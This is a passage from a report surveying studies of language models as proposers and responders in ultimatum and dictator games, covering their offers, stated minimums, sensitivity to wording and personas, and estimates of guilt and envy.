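The method can also exaggerate small differences. When GPT-5 mini advised a person facing an AI, it gave up 96% of the possible payoff, although it offered only a percent or two and set its minimum as a responder at about 1%. The method counts an offer just below that average minimum as a complete loss, even though the offer would often have been accepted.

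An even split also costs the proposer less against real people than the calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that everyone accepts 25% of the money. Under that assumption, an even split loses a third of the possible payoff. But real people often refuse offers a little above a quarter, and the surveys of human experiments put the most profitable offer at about 40% or half. If 40% is the best offer and everyone accepts it, the proposer can earn 60 of 100 dollars, and offering half gives up 10 of those 60, or 17%. If half is the best offer, an even split gives up nothing.

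Giving away 90% is a costly mistake, and the models gave odd reasons for it. When Araujo and Uhlig asked each model to explain its offer, the explanations for very generous offers focused on the risk of refusal. Several described a larger offer as safer because the responder's needs or minimum were unknown. Fairness mostly came up as a way to get the offer accepted. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep 1 dollar and give an AI 9, so that the AI would have enough incentive to accept "while not leaving myself completely destitute."

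Offering 90 dollars out of 100 is a very poor way to insure against refusal, because it leaves the proposer with only 10 if the responder accepts. Offering 50 leaves the proposer with 50, so it earns more on average unless the chance of acceptance is below 20%, and nearly all people accept half. A proposer who was worried about refusal and could do this calculation would stop at half.

Araujo and Uhlig present this puzzle as one of three main results in the abstract of their revised paper, where they state that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk." They were more cautious in the earlier version, warning that a model's stated reasons don't show that it reached its offer by coherent optimisation. The arithmetic supports this warning, because fear of refusal, the models' stated reason, would not lead a careful proposer to give away 90%.

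The explanations contain other mistakes. Some models called the ultimatum game zero-sum, although a refusal leaves both players worse off. Some recommended tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, in a game with one round. Araujo and Uhlig also criticise the claim that a very generous split is a Nash equilibrium. That claim is more defensible, since every split can be a Nash equilibrium, though backward induction rules out a very generous one.

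### The same models in both games

The best evidence on whether models respond to the threat of refusal comes from Polachek and colleagues, who tested ten models in both games. The table gives simple averages over the five sums they used, from 20 to 200,000 rupees. This report calls two of the models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, based on the version codes listed in the paper, although the paper calls them GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1.

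| Model | Gift as dictator | Offer as proposer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Opus 4.5 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

The first five models offered more when the other player could refuse, as people do, although GPT-3.5 did the opposite at the highest stake. The other five offered less on average when the other player could refuse, and so failed Polachek and colleagues' test of strategic understanding. The two groups don't divide neatly by age. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the ten models, is in the first group, and Sonnet 4.5, among the newest, is in the second. Sonnet's result also depends on the sum. With 2,000 rupees to divide, it gave 20% as a dictator and offered 40% as a proposer, as a strategic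 player would.

DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to the selfish player of economic theory. It gave away almost nothing as a dictator, and its most common offer as a proposer was 1 rupee. Polachek and colleagues print two of the chains of thought it wrote before choosing an offer. In both, with 20 rupees to divide, it writes that people tend to offer 30 to 40% and often refuse offers below 20%, weighs this against the instructions, and settles on 5 rupees. The second chain switches repeatedly between 1, 5, 8 and 10 rupees, and includes the remark that "the experiment is nudging me towards offering 1."

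It was right about the nudge, which comes from the Indian village experiment. The villagers, who got the same instructions, offered 19% on average. In the dictator version, Polachek and colleagues kept the advice to give as little as possible but dropped the argument that a responder who wants money should accept anything. A model that simply believed the longer argument might offer less in the ultimatum game than it gives as a dictator. This could be what happened with Kimi K1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It gave away about a third of the money as a dictator, but with 20 rupees at stake in the ultimatum game it offered exactly 1 rupee all 300 times. (One passage in the paper puts Kimi's offers above the villagers', but the paper's tables put them far below.)

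Results from a version of the ultimatum prompt that adds a request to respond as a human support this suspicion. All of the prompts already begin with nearly the same request, yet repeating it raised the estimated offer by about 30 percentage points for Kimi, 21 for Opus 4.5 and 15 for GPT-4. Sonnet's offer fell by about 7 points, to exactly 30% in all 1,500 answers. Offers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. For the models whose offers did change, the size of the offer seems to depend partly on whether they give more weight to the instruction to act like a human or to the conflicting instruction to offer the minimum.

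Those 1,500 identical answers from Sonnet also show that repetition can reveal very little. With the original prompt, it offered 40% of 200 rupees every time, and as a dictator it gave away half of the same sum.

Nine of the ten models offered less when the prompt mentioned that the player already had 493 rupees, as it did in half of the runs. The drop was about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi and 9 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The villagers' offers did not depend significantly on their earlier earnings.

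The size of the stake had no consistent effect on the models' offers either. The villagers offered 24% of 20 rupees and 12% of 20,000. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell steadily as the sum grew, from 6% to nothing. GPT-5 offered 50% of the smallest sum, 42% of 20,000 rupees and 48% of 200,000. Opus 4.5's offers rose from 23% of 20 rupees to 37% of 200, then fell to 8% of 2,000, so results at one stake are a poor guide to results at the next.

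### How far a result carries over to new wordings

All these experiments change the wording in a few ways that the researchers chose. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tested the effect of wording more systematically by writing 40 descriptions of each of seven economic games, with the same rules and payoffs but different stories and styles. The proposer in the ultimatum game might be "Player A" in one version and "Employee 47" in another.

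For each game, the researchers fitted a simple formula that predicts a model's choice from the payoffs alone, using the model's answers to some descriptions of the game. They then applied the formula to a description they had left out and compared it with a formula fitted directly to that description. If wording has no effect, the two formulas should match. They measured the mismatch with total variation distance, which ranges from 0, when the predictions and choices have the same joint distribution under both formulas, to 1, when the two distributions do not overlap.

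The mismatch averaged 0.53 in the dictator game and 0.48 in the ultimatum game, compared with 0.05 in a game about choosing between lotteries. It was also high in the other games in which players can be fair or cooperative, one about trust and one about contributing to a public good. So the models reacted to the wording much more in games that involve sharing than in a game that mainly calls for arithmetic.

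These scores measure whether the predictions differ, not how many percentage points an offer moves, so a small but consistent difference can produce a high score. The four models in this comparison, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemma 3 12B and two versions of Llama 3.1, are also fairly weak. DeepSeek-R1 did well on three other games, but Dong and colleagues did not test it on the dictator or ultimatum game.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step before answering. Averaged over all seven games, this reduced the mismatch by about 13%. In the ultimatum game, however, it increased the mismatch by 21%, and for GPT-4.1 nano by 74%. They suggest that written reasoning can make a model focus on the fairness themes of a particular story. That would fit the explanations Araujo and Uhlig collected, in which reasoning about the risk of refusal could end in an offer of 90%.

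### What an even split is evidence of

Recipients in the dictator game can't refuse, so fear of refusal can't explain an even split there, but it seems to raise some ultimatum offers. DeepSeek-R1 gave nothing as a dictator but offered a little as a proposer, and its chain of thought includes reasoning about how low an offer it can make. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each offered about 15 percentage points more when the other player could refuse. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave nearly half as dictators and offered less as proposers, so fear of refusal doesn't explain their offers.

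A model may also be repeating material about these experiments from its training data. DeepSeek-R1 clearly drew on such material when it recalled typical human offers. Araujo and Uhlig considered whether their models copied answers from the experimental literature, and judged from the models' written explanations that this played little or no role. The explanations are weak evidence, because a model could repeat a familiar answer without mentioning its source, and Araujo and Uhlig themselves say the explanations are not a reliable guide to what produced the offer.

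Unusual versions of the dictator game provide better evidence. Einwiller and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku to divide kilograms of rice or a sum with 20 decimal places, and both models still gave about half. Few textbooks describe such games, so these two models don't seem to be recalling one famous experiment. They could still be following a general rule that the obvious way to divide anything is in half, which is how Dodivers and Rafaï interpret GPT-3.5's choices. To distinguish that rule from a concern for fairness, an experimenter could, for example, make each token worth twice as much to the recipient as to the dictator. A dictator who wants equal earnings would give away a third of the tokens, while one who follows the rule would give away half.

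If a model consistently chooses even splits, it is reasonable to say it prefers them, whatever the reason. That makes much less sense for Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini's generosity depends on a currency's abbreviation, and Llama's offer falls from 92% to 20% when a person stands to gain. An offer measured from either model is better treated as a result for one prompt.

The drop in Llama's offers matters to anyone who would use a model as a bargainer, because the model would be dividing that person's money rather than imaginary money of its own. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and both Llamas were on average less generous when they advised a person than when they played for themselves. The largest offers came from models playing for themselves. When models represented a person and the responder was also a person, several offered so little that a typical human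 responder would have refused.

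## Which offers models refuse

A responder can gain from being willing to refuse only if it actually refuses low offers, and most tested models accept them. GPT-4 accepted nearly every positive offer in a standard ultimatum game. GPT-4o, which gives away half as a dictator, sets its minimum acceptable offer at 1 dollar out of 100. The models that demand close to half are mostly small ones, or larger ones playing the part of a person.

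In these experiments, "refusal" can mean that a model predicts a person would refuse an offer, names a minimum above the offer, or turns down an offer that a proposer has actually made. These measures can give different results, though studies often treat them as interchangeable. A model can predict that people refuse 10% of the money but accept 10% itself, and a model that names 40% as its minimum might still accept 20%.

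### Predicting what a person would refuse

The first experiments with models as responders used them to simulate people. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) gave OpenAI's models a short scenario in which, for example, Mr. Wagner has 10 dollars and offers Ms. Huang 4 of them. The text stops just before her decision, and the researchers measured how likely the model was to continue with "accept" or "reject". They tested every whole-dollar offer from 0 to 10 with 10,000 pairs of names. To avoid tuning the prompt towards the result they hoped for, they settled its wording before looking at any decisions and chose a prompt that the models nearly always continued with one of the two words.

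Text-davinci-002, a predecessor of ChatGPT and the largest model in this test, came close to the human pattern. Its characters almost always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1. The smaller models accepted offers at about the same rate regardless of the amount.

Although text-davinci-002 matched people in this way, it had no minimum of its own, because its answers depended on whether the characters were called Mr. or Ms. When a woman offered a man 2 dollars, he accepted about 60% of the time, but when a man offered a woman the same amount, she accepted about 20% of the time. The model may also have matched people partly by recalling what it had read about the game. Aher and colleagues wrote new versions of their other three experiments in case the models had read about the originals, but they used the ultimatum game in its familiar form.

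In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to impersonate "a human called Jerry" and to accept or refuse each possible offer out of 10 dollars, ten times each. GPT-4 refused offers below about 20%. When the prompt added that Jerry cared a lot about fairness, it generally refused uneven splits. Without that addition, it was slightly more willing to accept low offers than real people, who, according to the paper, often refuse less than 30%.

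The researchers then trained a small neural network to imitate Jerry's answers and paired it with a simple program that learned by trial and error which offers earned it the most. Against a responder trained only to collect money, the program learned to make very unequal offers, which the responder accepted. Against the ordinary Jerry it settled on 8 dollars for itself and 2 for him, and against the fair Jerry on roughly half. This is a small example of how refusing low offers can lead to better ones. The program had no preference for fairness, but it had enough practice to learn what Jerry would refuse.

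Other researchers use language models to simulate particular people. *Cross-Centaur* (2026), for example, uses them to predict individual decisions in psychological tasks, including the minimum offers that people set as responders in an ultimatum game. A good score would show that a model can predict which offers people refuse, which is useful to a proposer, but it would reveal little about which offers the model itself would accept.

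### Answering an actual offer

GPT-4 accepted nearly every offer above zero when it was not asked to play Jerry. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) built NegotiationArena, a platform on which models exchange proposals in a fixed format. In one test, they offered GPT-4 every amount from 0 to 10 units out of 10, with 20 trials for each.

In Guo's five-round game, the same version of GPT-4, given the fairness prompt, refused 17.8% of offers from selfish proposers. The persona prompt probably accounts for part of the difference, and the repeated rounds may too, since a refusal can lead to a better offer in the next round.

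Bianchi and colleagues also found that changing the rules made GPT-4 refuse offers even without a persona. They added a turn at the start, so that the first player makes a proposal, the second player makes a counterproposal, and the first player then accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In this longer game, GPT-4 became less likely to accept as the offer shrank. By backward induction the extra turn is irrelevant, because the last two turns are an ultimatum game with the roles swapped, so a model that accepts any positive amount in the short game should do the same here.

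Their explanation is that GPT-4 had learned the textbook answer to a famous game. In the short version, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name, and the standard analysis of that game recommends taking any positive offer. The longer version looks less familiar, so GPT-4 no longer recalled the rule. Who held the money might also have mattered. The first player starts with all of it, so in the longer game the responder is asked to give up most of a sum it already has. A person might resist that more strongly than a low offer from someone else's money, and a model trained on human writing could do the same.

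Either way, the result makes it harder to generalize from experiments that use the standard rules, because few real negotiations look like a textbook ultimatum game. A model that accepts 1 dollar in the laboratory might hold out for more when negotiating a contract. It might also be less predictable, which is a disadvantage for a responder who needs the proposer to know which offers it will refuse.

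Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, tested Google's small model Gemma 7B as both proposer and responder. The sum to be split ranged from 2 to 10, offers were whole numbers, and they ran each set-up 100 times. They defined the model's minimum as the lowest offer it accepted more than half the time. Gemma's minimum was close to 1, the smallest positive offer possible. When the prompt gave the players a gender, its minimum was slightly higher, around 1.5, and it offered between 46 and 48% as a proposer.

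Gemma 7B therefore looks like the generous player with no envy, who offers nearly half and accepts any offer. But the method is fairly coarse. One unit is 10% of the money when there are 10 units and 25% when there are 4, so the experiment can't show how Gemma would respond to an offer of 3%. It would also count a model as accepting 1 unit even if the model refused it in four out of ten trials.

#### Refusals and mood

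Sad people refuse unfair offers more often than people in a neutral mood, and disgust has a similar effect. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, looked for the same effects in models from three open families, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. They varied the total from 5 to 15 dollars and made every whole-dollar offer below half, giving 47 offers of between about 7 and 47% of the money. The model had to answer each with one word, ACCEPT or REJECT.

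Researchers induced sadness and disgust in two ways. In priming, the prompt describes a feeling and asks the model to take it on. Steering alters a model's internal activity while it runs, in this case by adding a pattern associated with one of the emotions. Most of the models refused more unfair offers under either emotion than without it. The clearest exception was the version of Olmo 3 that doesn't reason before answering, whose refusals changed less or decreased.

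The models actually refuse these offers, but priming makes the refusals partly simulated again. Tak and colleagues observe that a model primed with an emotion reasons calmly about how someone feeling it ought to choose, whereas steering makes the reasoning itself sound emotional. They also suggest that the effects may be so consistent in this game because the human findings are well known and probably appear in the training data. A model told to be sad may therefore refuse offers because it has learned that sad people do.

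The refusal rate pools all 47 offers, so a rise could come from the model turning down 10%, 40% or both. The difference is important for a bargainer because refusing 10% gives up little money and can pressure the proposer to offer more, while many selfish proposers would never offer more than 40%.

### The minimum that models state

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) asks the model for the smallest offer it would accept, while *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) has the model accept or refuse a particular offer.

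GPT-4o is the plainest example of a generous model with a low stated minimum. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected 100 valid answers in each role from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. GPT-4o always gave away exactly 50 of 100 dollars as a dictator and named a minimum of exactly 1 dollar as a responder. On average, Llama and Qwen also stated lower minimums than people, but DeepSeek did not.

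GPT-4o still passed the paper's version of a Turing test as the responder. The test compares one answer drawn from the model with one drawn from the human data to see which is more likely to have come from a person. A minimum of 1 dollar can pass because many people also give that answer. But GPT-4o always gives it, while a proposer who meets a random person has to allow for the chance that they will demand more.

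Stated minimums also change easily. Wang and colleagues gave each model 14 personas that varied traits such as gender, age and occupation, and compared the answers with those it gave without a persona. Across the four models, the stated minimum changed significantly in 29 of 56 comparisons, more than any other choice in the study. In a game about contributing to a public good, only 7 of 56 changed. Having the models choose from a list instead of answering freely also altered 11 of the 20 results across all the games. In the ultimatum game, the listed options went up in steps of 5 dollars, so GPT-4o's usual answer of 1 dollar wasn't on the list.

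Araujo and Uhlig asked each of the six models they had tested as proposers for the lowest share it would accept. The table shows each model's average answer beside its average offer.

| Model | Average offer | Average stated minimum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
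| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini is self-interested in both roles, offering little and accepting almost anything. Llama 3.3 70B offers 44% on average but would accept 10%. Mistral 7B offers more than half and requires nearly half, though its answers vary considerably between runs. The small Llama requires at least half unless it plays for itself against another AI. Gemma and DeepSeek fall in between, each accepting as little as about half of what it offers.

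Models that offer more also tend to set higher minimums for what they will accept. The correlation across these six models is about 0.9, but six is a very small sample and the larger Llama clearly departs from the pattern. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B offer an even split without setting a high minimum. In earlier experiments cited by Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, people who offered more also named higher minimums, and responders were more likely to refuse an offer below what they would have proposed themselves.

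A rough calculation shows how much a model's minimum acceptable offer matters. Suppose each model plays once as proposer and once as responder, with 100 dollars to split each time, against a purely self-interested opponent who knows and believes its stated minimum. Mistral keeps about 38 dollars as proposer and collects about 47 as responder, for a total of 85. Llama 3.3 70B keeps about 56 as proposer but collects only 10 as responder, for a total of 66. GPT-5 mini ends up with about 93. Mistral's high minimum makes up for much of what it gives away as proposer, provided that the opponent believes it will refuse anything lower. If the opponent offers 1 dollar and Mistral refuses, its total falls to 38.

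The two models with the highest minimums are also the smallest, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, so it is doubtful that they worked out that a high minimum helps in bargaining. They may simply associate an acceptable share with half.

Larger sums lowered the minimum acceptable share for three of the six models, as they do for people. Each time the sum grew tenfold, the minimum fell by 6.6 percentage points for DeepSeek, 5.8 for Gemma and 4.9 for the small Llama. It did not change with the sum for GPT-5 mini or Mistral, and it rose slightly for the larger Llama.

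### Refusing on someone else's behalf

As with offers, Araujo and Uhlig had the models state minimums both when playing for themselves and when advising a person. The table shows how many percentage points the minimum changed when a model was advising instead of playing.

| Model | Proposer is an AI | Proposer is a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | −0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −12.0 | +5.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −11.4 | no estimate |
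| Llama 3.3 70B | −25.0 | +0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | −5.4 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +41.5 | −3.9 |

Acting for a principal changed the models' minimum acceptable offers most when the proposer was another AI, and usually lowered them. Against an AI, Llama 3.3 70B's minimum averaged about 28% when it played for itself, but it advised a person in the same position to accept about 3%. The small Llama's minimum rose instead, from about 9% for itself to half for a person. When the proposer was human, acting for a principal changed no model's minimum by more than 6 percentage points.

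The larger Llama's 28% hides a strange rise with the size of the sum. According to Araujo and Uhlig's regressions, the minimum it wanted from another AI went from about 2% of 10 dollars to about 53% of 10,000. In the other three situations, its minimum started near 7% and fell towards zero as the sum grew. Gemma's minimum also fell when it advised one person facing another, from about 35% of 10 dollars to almost nothing at 10,000. A principal who tested Gemma on small sums would therefore overestimate how firm it would be with large ones.

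Several of the same models also recommended lower offers when advising a principal than they made for themselves. Offering less and accepting less are both steps towards the textbook solution, so these models may treat a request for help with "an economic problem" as a question about game theory. That phrase appears only in the proposer's prompt, but the responder's prompt also changes its wording. Models playing for themselves had to give the lowest share they "would" accept, while advisers had to give the lowest share the person "should" accept. People might also answer these questions differently, since the first calls for a prediction and the second for a recommendation. Only a new experiment with matching verbs could separate the effect of having a principal from the effect of the verb.

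A lower minimum can cost the principal money if the proposer finds out about it beforehand. Llama 3.3 70B tells its principals to accept a few percent, so an AI proposer that had tested the model could offer them just that.

### Whether a stated minimum predicts a refusal

None of these studies tests a model's stated minimum with offers above and below it. But Araujo and Uhlig use stated minimums to estimate how much money models give up when proposing splits to other AIs, so those estimates would be wrong for any model that accepts less than its stated minimum.

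Comparing studies gives some indirect evidence on whether a model's responses to offers match the minimum it says it would accept. GPT-4 accepted nearly every positive offer it received, and the later GPT-4o stated a minimum of 1 dollar, so the two methods roughly agree for OpenAI's models of that period. Gemma 7B accepted the smallest offers available, which were at least 10% of the money, and Gemma 3 27B stated a minimum of about 12%, so these results could agree too. This evidence is only suggestive, because each pair consists of two different models given different prompts.

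A gap between the minimum a model states and what it accepts matters most for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, because a model that states a minimum near zero can hardly be overstating it. If Mistral asks for 47% and then accepts 20%, any proposer who tries 20% will soon stop offering more. There is some reason to suspect such a gap, since human responders are less willing to accept when they must name a cutoff in advance than when they answer an actual offer. However, GPT-4's refusals in the three-turn game suggest that models can be firmer in some settings than their textbook answers indicate.

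The missing test would take little compute. An experimenter could ask a model for its minimum in a hundred fresh contexts, then offer it every share from 1 to 50% in others, and find the share at which it starts to accept more often than not. A second version would make the offer in the same conversation where the model stated its minimum. The model might then refuse low offers that it would have accepted in a fresh context, to stay consistent with its stated minimum. The second version is more useful for studying bargaining, because a proposer can respond to a minimum only after learning what it is.

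## Estimates of guilt and envy in models

Several groups of researchers have estimated guilt and envy from models' choices. Most estimates are higher for models than for people on guilt and lower on envy, which would make models generous as proposers and willing to accept low offers as responders. However, some of the numbers are poorly measured, and the best evidence for this pattern comes from a single model, GPT-4o.

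### From choices to numbers

The quickest method runs the formula for refusals backwards. A responder with envy refuses anything below envy / (1 + 2 × envy), so a responder whose minimum acceptable offer is *m* must have

envy = *m* / (1 − 2*m*)

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) applied this method to GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and other models of that period, which divided sums of 2 to 10 dollars. They concluded that the models had more guilt and less envy than people.

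The finding about guilt is doubtful, because Ross and colleagues calculated guilt as 1 minus the average offer. GPT-4 offered 46% and so gets a guilt score of 0.54, while the more generous GPT-3.5 Turbo offered 62% and gets only 0.38. A proposer who offered nothing would get 1. People who offer 40% would get 0.6, more than any of the models. The formula comes from a 2011 paper by Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann. It makes sense if the number subtracted is the smallest equal payment to both players that a dictator would prefer to keeping the whole sum, but an average offer doesn't measure that.

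Corazzini and colleagues estimated a guilt of 0.542 and an envy of 0.454 for Gemma 7B. The same rule gives this guilt figure for an average offer of 45.8%. The envy figure is too high for a model that accepts almost any positive offer, probably because the units are coarse. With 4 units to divide, a responder who accepts any positive offer has a measured minimum of 1 in 4, and the formula gives an envy of 0.5. With 10 units, the measured minimum is 1 in 10 and the formula gives 0.125.

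A better method, maximum likelihood, allows for the fact that players don't always make the same choice. It has three steps:

1. Pick trial values for guilt and envy, and use the formula to work out what each available choice is worth to the player.
2. Add random noise, so that the player usually but not always takes the best choice. In the standard version, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(value / noise).
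3. Calculate how probable the observed choices are under these values, then search for the guilt, envy and noise that make them most probable.

Suppose a dictator can keep a pie of size 1 or give away half. With guilt of 0.6, keeping everything is worth 0.4 and giving half is worth 0.5. If the noise is 0.1, the odds of giving half are exp(0.1 / 0.1), or about 2.7 to 1, so the dictator gives half 73% of the time. But guilt of 0.7 with noise of 0.2 also predicts 73%. To tell these two combinations apart, researchers need choices with different trade-offs.

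### Ten models as dictators

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) applied maximum likelihood estimation to the results of dictator games played by ten open-weight models. In their version, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. B can refuse, but A then keeps the whole pot, so A has no reason to fear a refusal.

The control was the pie game, in which Player A divides the pot into two accounts and Player B chooses which one to take. A selfish Player A should divide the pot evenly, because B will take the larger account, and so should a fair one.

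The researchers described the games in three ways. In the first-person version, the model and the user are the two players. In the third-person version, the model reads about Players A and B and takes the role of A. In the adviser version, it recommends a division to A. The researchers also varied the size of the pot and whether they asked for a reason, and collected about 120 answers per model in each game. The table shows the gifts in the dictator game that their regressions imply when the model gives no reason.

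| Model | Adviser | Third person | First person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 53% | 54% | 51% |

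Cook and colleagues conclude that most models favour an even split, but only the last three in the table stay close to half in every version. Scout and both versions of Mistral Small recommend giving almost nothing when they advise Player A, but give about half when they play as A. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference. Araujo and Uhlig also found several models less generous as advisers than as players, so a guilt estimate from a model playing for itself may not apply when it bargains for someone else.

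In the pie game, the eight models with reported results all divided the pot close to evenly. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that answers "half" to every question would do the same. Gemma 3 is the clearest case of a model that treats the games differently, since it splits the pie evenly but gives nothing as a dictator. Its selfishness is easily changed, however. When the researchers had models play as one of 60 fictional Americans, Gemma's gifts rose, and the choice of persona accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in them, compared with less than 6% for the other six models tested this way.

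The reasons models gave for their offers make it harder to interpret the gifts as guilt. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was partly that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%. Gemma's explanation for its tiny offers was that the other player would probably accept "something rather than nothing." Both reasons apply to the ultimatum game but are irrelevant when a refusal would give Player A the whole pot. If Phi 4 made its offer because it wrongly treated refusal as a risk, the formula will still count the offer as guilt. Offers also moved towards zero when the researchers disguised the game as a currency trade.

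### What the dictator estimates show

Cook and colleagues use alpha for guilt and beta for envy, the reverse of the usual labels. They report both as logarithms, which the table converts to plain numbers. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its answers never varied.

| Model | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.3 |
| Phi 4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.6 | 1.7 |
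| Mistral v0.3 7B | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 3.7 | 1.1 |

Eight of the nine models have an estimated guilt above 0.5, the threshold for giving half as a dictator, and Maverick is below it. But a single estimate per model doesn't show the effect of framing. Mistral Small 3.1 has an estimated guilt of 1.5, while its advice to give away about 1% fits a guilt below 0.5.

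The eight high estimates are also all above 1, which is hard to believe. As Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) explain in *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, a player with guilt above 1 would throw away their own money just to reduce their lead over the other player. With its estimated guilt of 3.7, OLMo would refuse 60 dollars out of 100, because the guilt from being 20 dollars ahead would outweigh the 60 dollars.

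The sizes of the guilt and envy estimates are unreliable because many combinations of guilt, envy and noise predict exactly the same dictator gifts. For example, guilt of 0.75 with no envy and noise of 0.1 predicts the same gifts as guilt of 1 with envy of 0.5 and noise of 0.2. In the first case, giving half is worth 0.05 more than giving 40% and 0.1 more than giving 60%. In the second, both differences double, but so does the noise, so the probabilities stay the same. Dictator gifts can therefore show whether guilt is above or below 0.5, but not how far. The paper's mostly small standard errors don't solve this problem, because they measure how much the estimates change when the same procedure runs on resampled answers.

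The comparison with people also confuses guilt with envy. Cook and colleagues use alpha for guilt, but they compare it with a human alpha whose logarithm is −0.86, citing a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi in which alpha is envy. That meta-analysis pooled 85 estimates from 26 articles and found an average of 0.426 for envy (logarithm −0.85) and 0.290 for guilt (logarithm −1.24). The second human figure in the Federal Reserve paper, −0.71, matches neither average. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), a later version with more data, puts envy at 0.467 and guilt at 0.331.

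Correcting the labels makes the gap in guilt look larger. The average person's guilt is about 0.3, below the threshold of 0.5, while eight of the nine models are above it. This part of the conclusion holds, at least for models cast as players.

The envy estimates are almost no evidence of whether the models would refuse low offers. Taken literally, an envy of 1.1 would make OLMo refuse anything below 34%, and an envy of 3.3 would make Maverick refuse anything below 43%, but neither model received an offer in this experiment. The estimates depend on how rarely the models gave away more than half as dictators, which is the only way a dictator can fall behind. Even a player with no envy avoids such gifts, because they cost money. A responder who refuses a low offer, by contrast, gives up money to avoid being behind.

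### GPT-4o in both roles

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o act as both proposer and responder. It took its design and human results from *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2023), which reports the Tilburg experiment that Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe also used.

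The proposer has 100 points and chooses between an even split and one particular uneven split. The responder decides whether to accept the uneven one. If the responder refuses, each player still gets 10 points. The model had to state its choice in both roles and how often it expected other players to make each choice. Its answer could be no longer than 20 characters, so it could not reason in writing first. The researchers ran each of the six games 50 times and compared the answers with those of 112 people.

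| Uneven split | GPT-4o proposes even split | People propose even split | GPT-4o accepts uneven split | People accept uneven split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 100% | 49% | 100% | 96% |
| 65/35 | 96% | 52% | 100% | 96% |
| 70/30 | 100% | 46% | 100% | 96% |
| 75/25 | 94% | 43% | 100% | 90% |
| 80/20 | 94% | 60% | 96% | 88% |
| 85/15 | 92% | 60% | 54% | 81% |
| Average | 96% | 51% | 92% | 91% |

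GPT-4o proposed the even split almost every time, about twice as often as people did. As a responder, it accepted uneven offers about as often as people did on average. But it accepted nearly every offer of 20% or more and refused almost half of the 15% offers, which people usually accepted.

Lu and colleagues then fitted the formula to GPT-4o's choices in these games and twelve others. Six of the twelve were about trust, and six were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. They also included the moral weight described earlier.

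| | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Envy | 0.035 | 0.16 |
| Moral weight | 0.05 | 0.10 |

GPT-4o's guilt of 0.61 is above 0.5, so the formula predicts that it would give away half as a dictator. A person with the average guilt of 0.24 would keep everything. In a standard ultimatum game, the minimum acceptable offers would be

GPT-4o: 0.035 / (1 + 2 × 0.035) = 3.3%

People: 0.16 / (1 + 2 × 0.16) = 12.1%

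Including the moral weight raises these percentages only slightly, to about 3.5% and 13.1%. A selfish proposer who knew GPT-4o's numbers could offer it 4 dollars out of 100 and expect it to accept. That is close to the 1 dollar minimum GPT-4o stated in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which used a different method.

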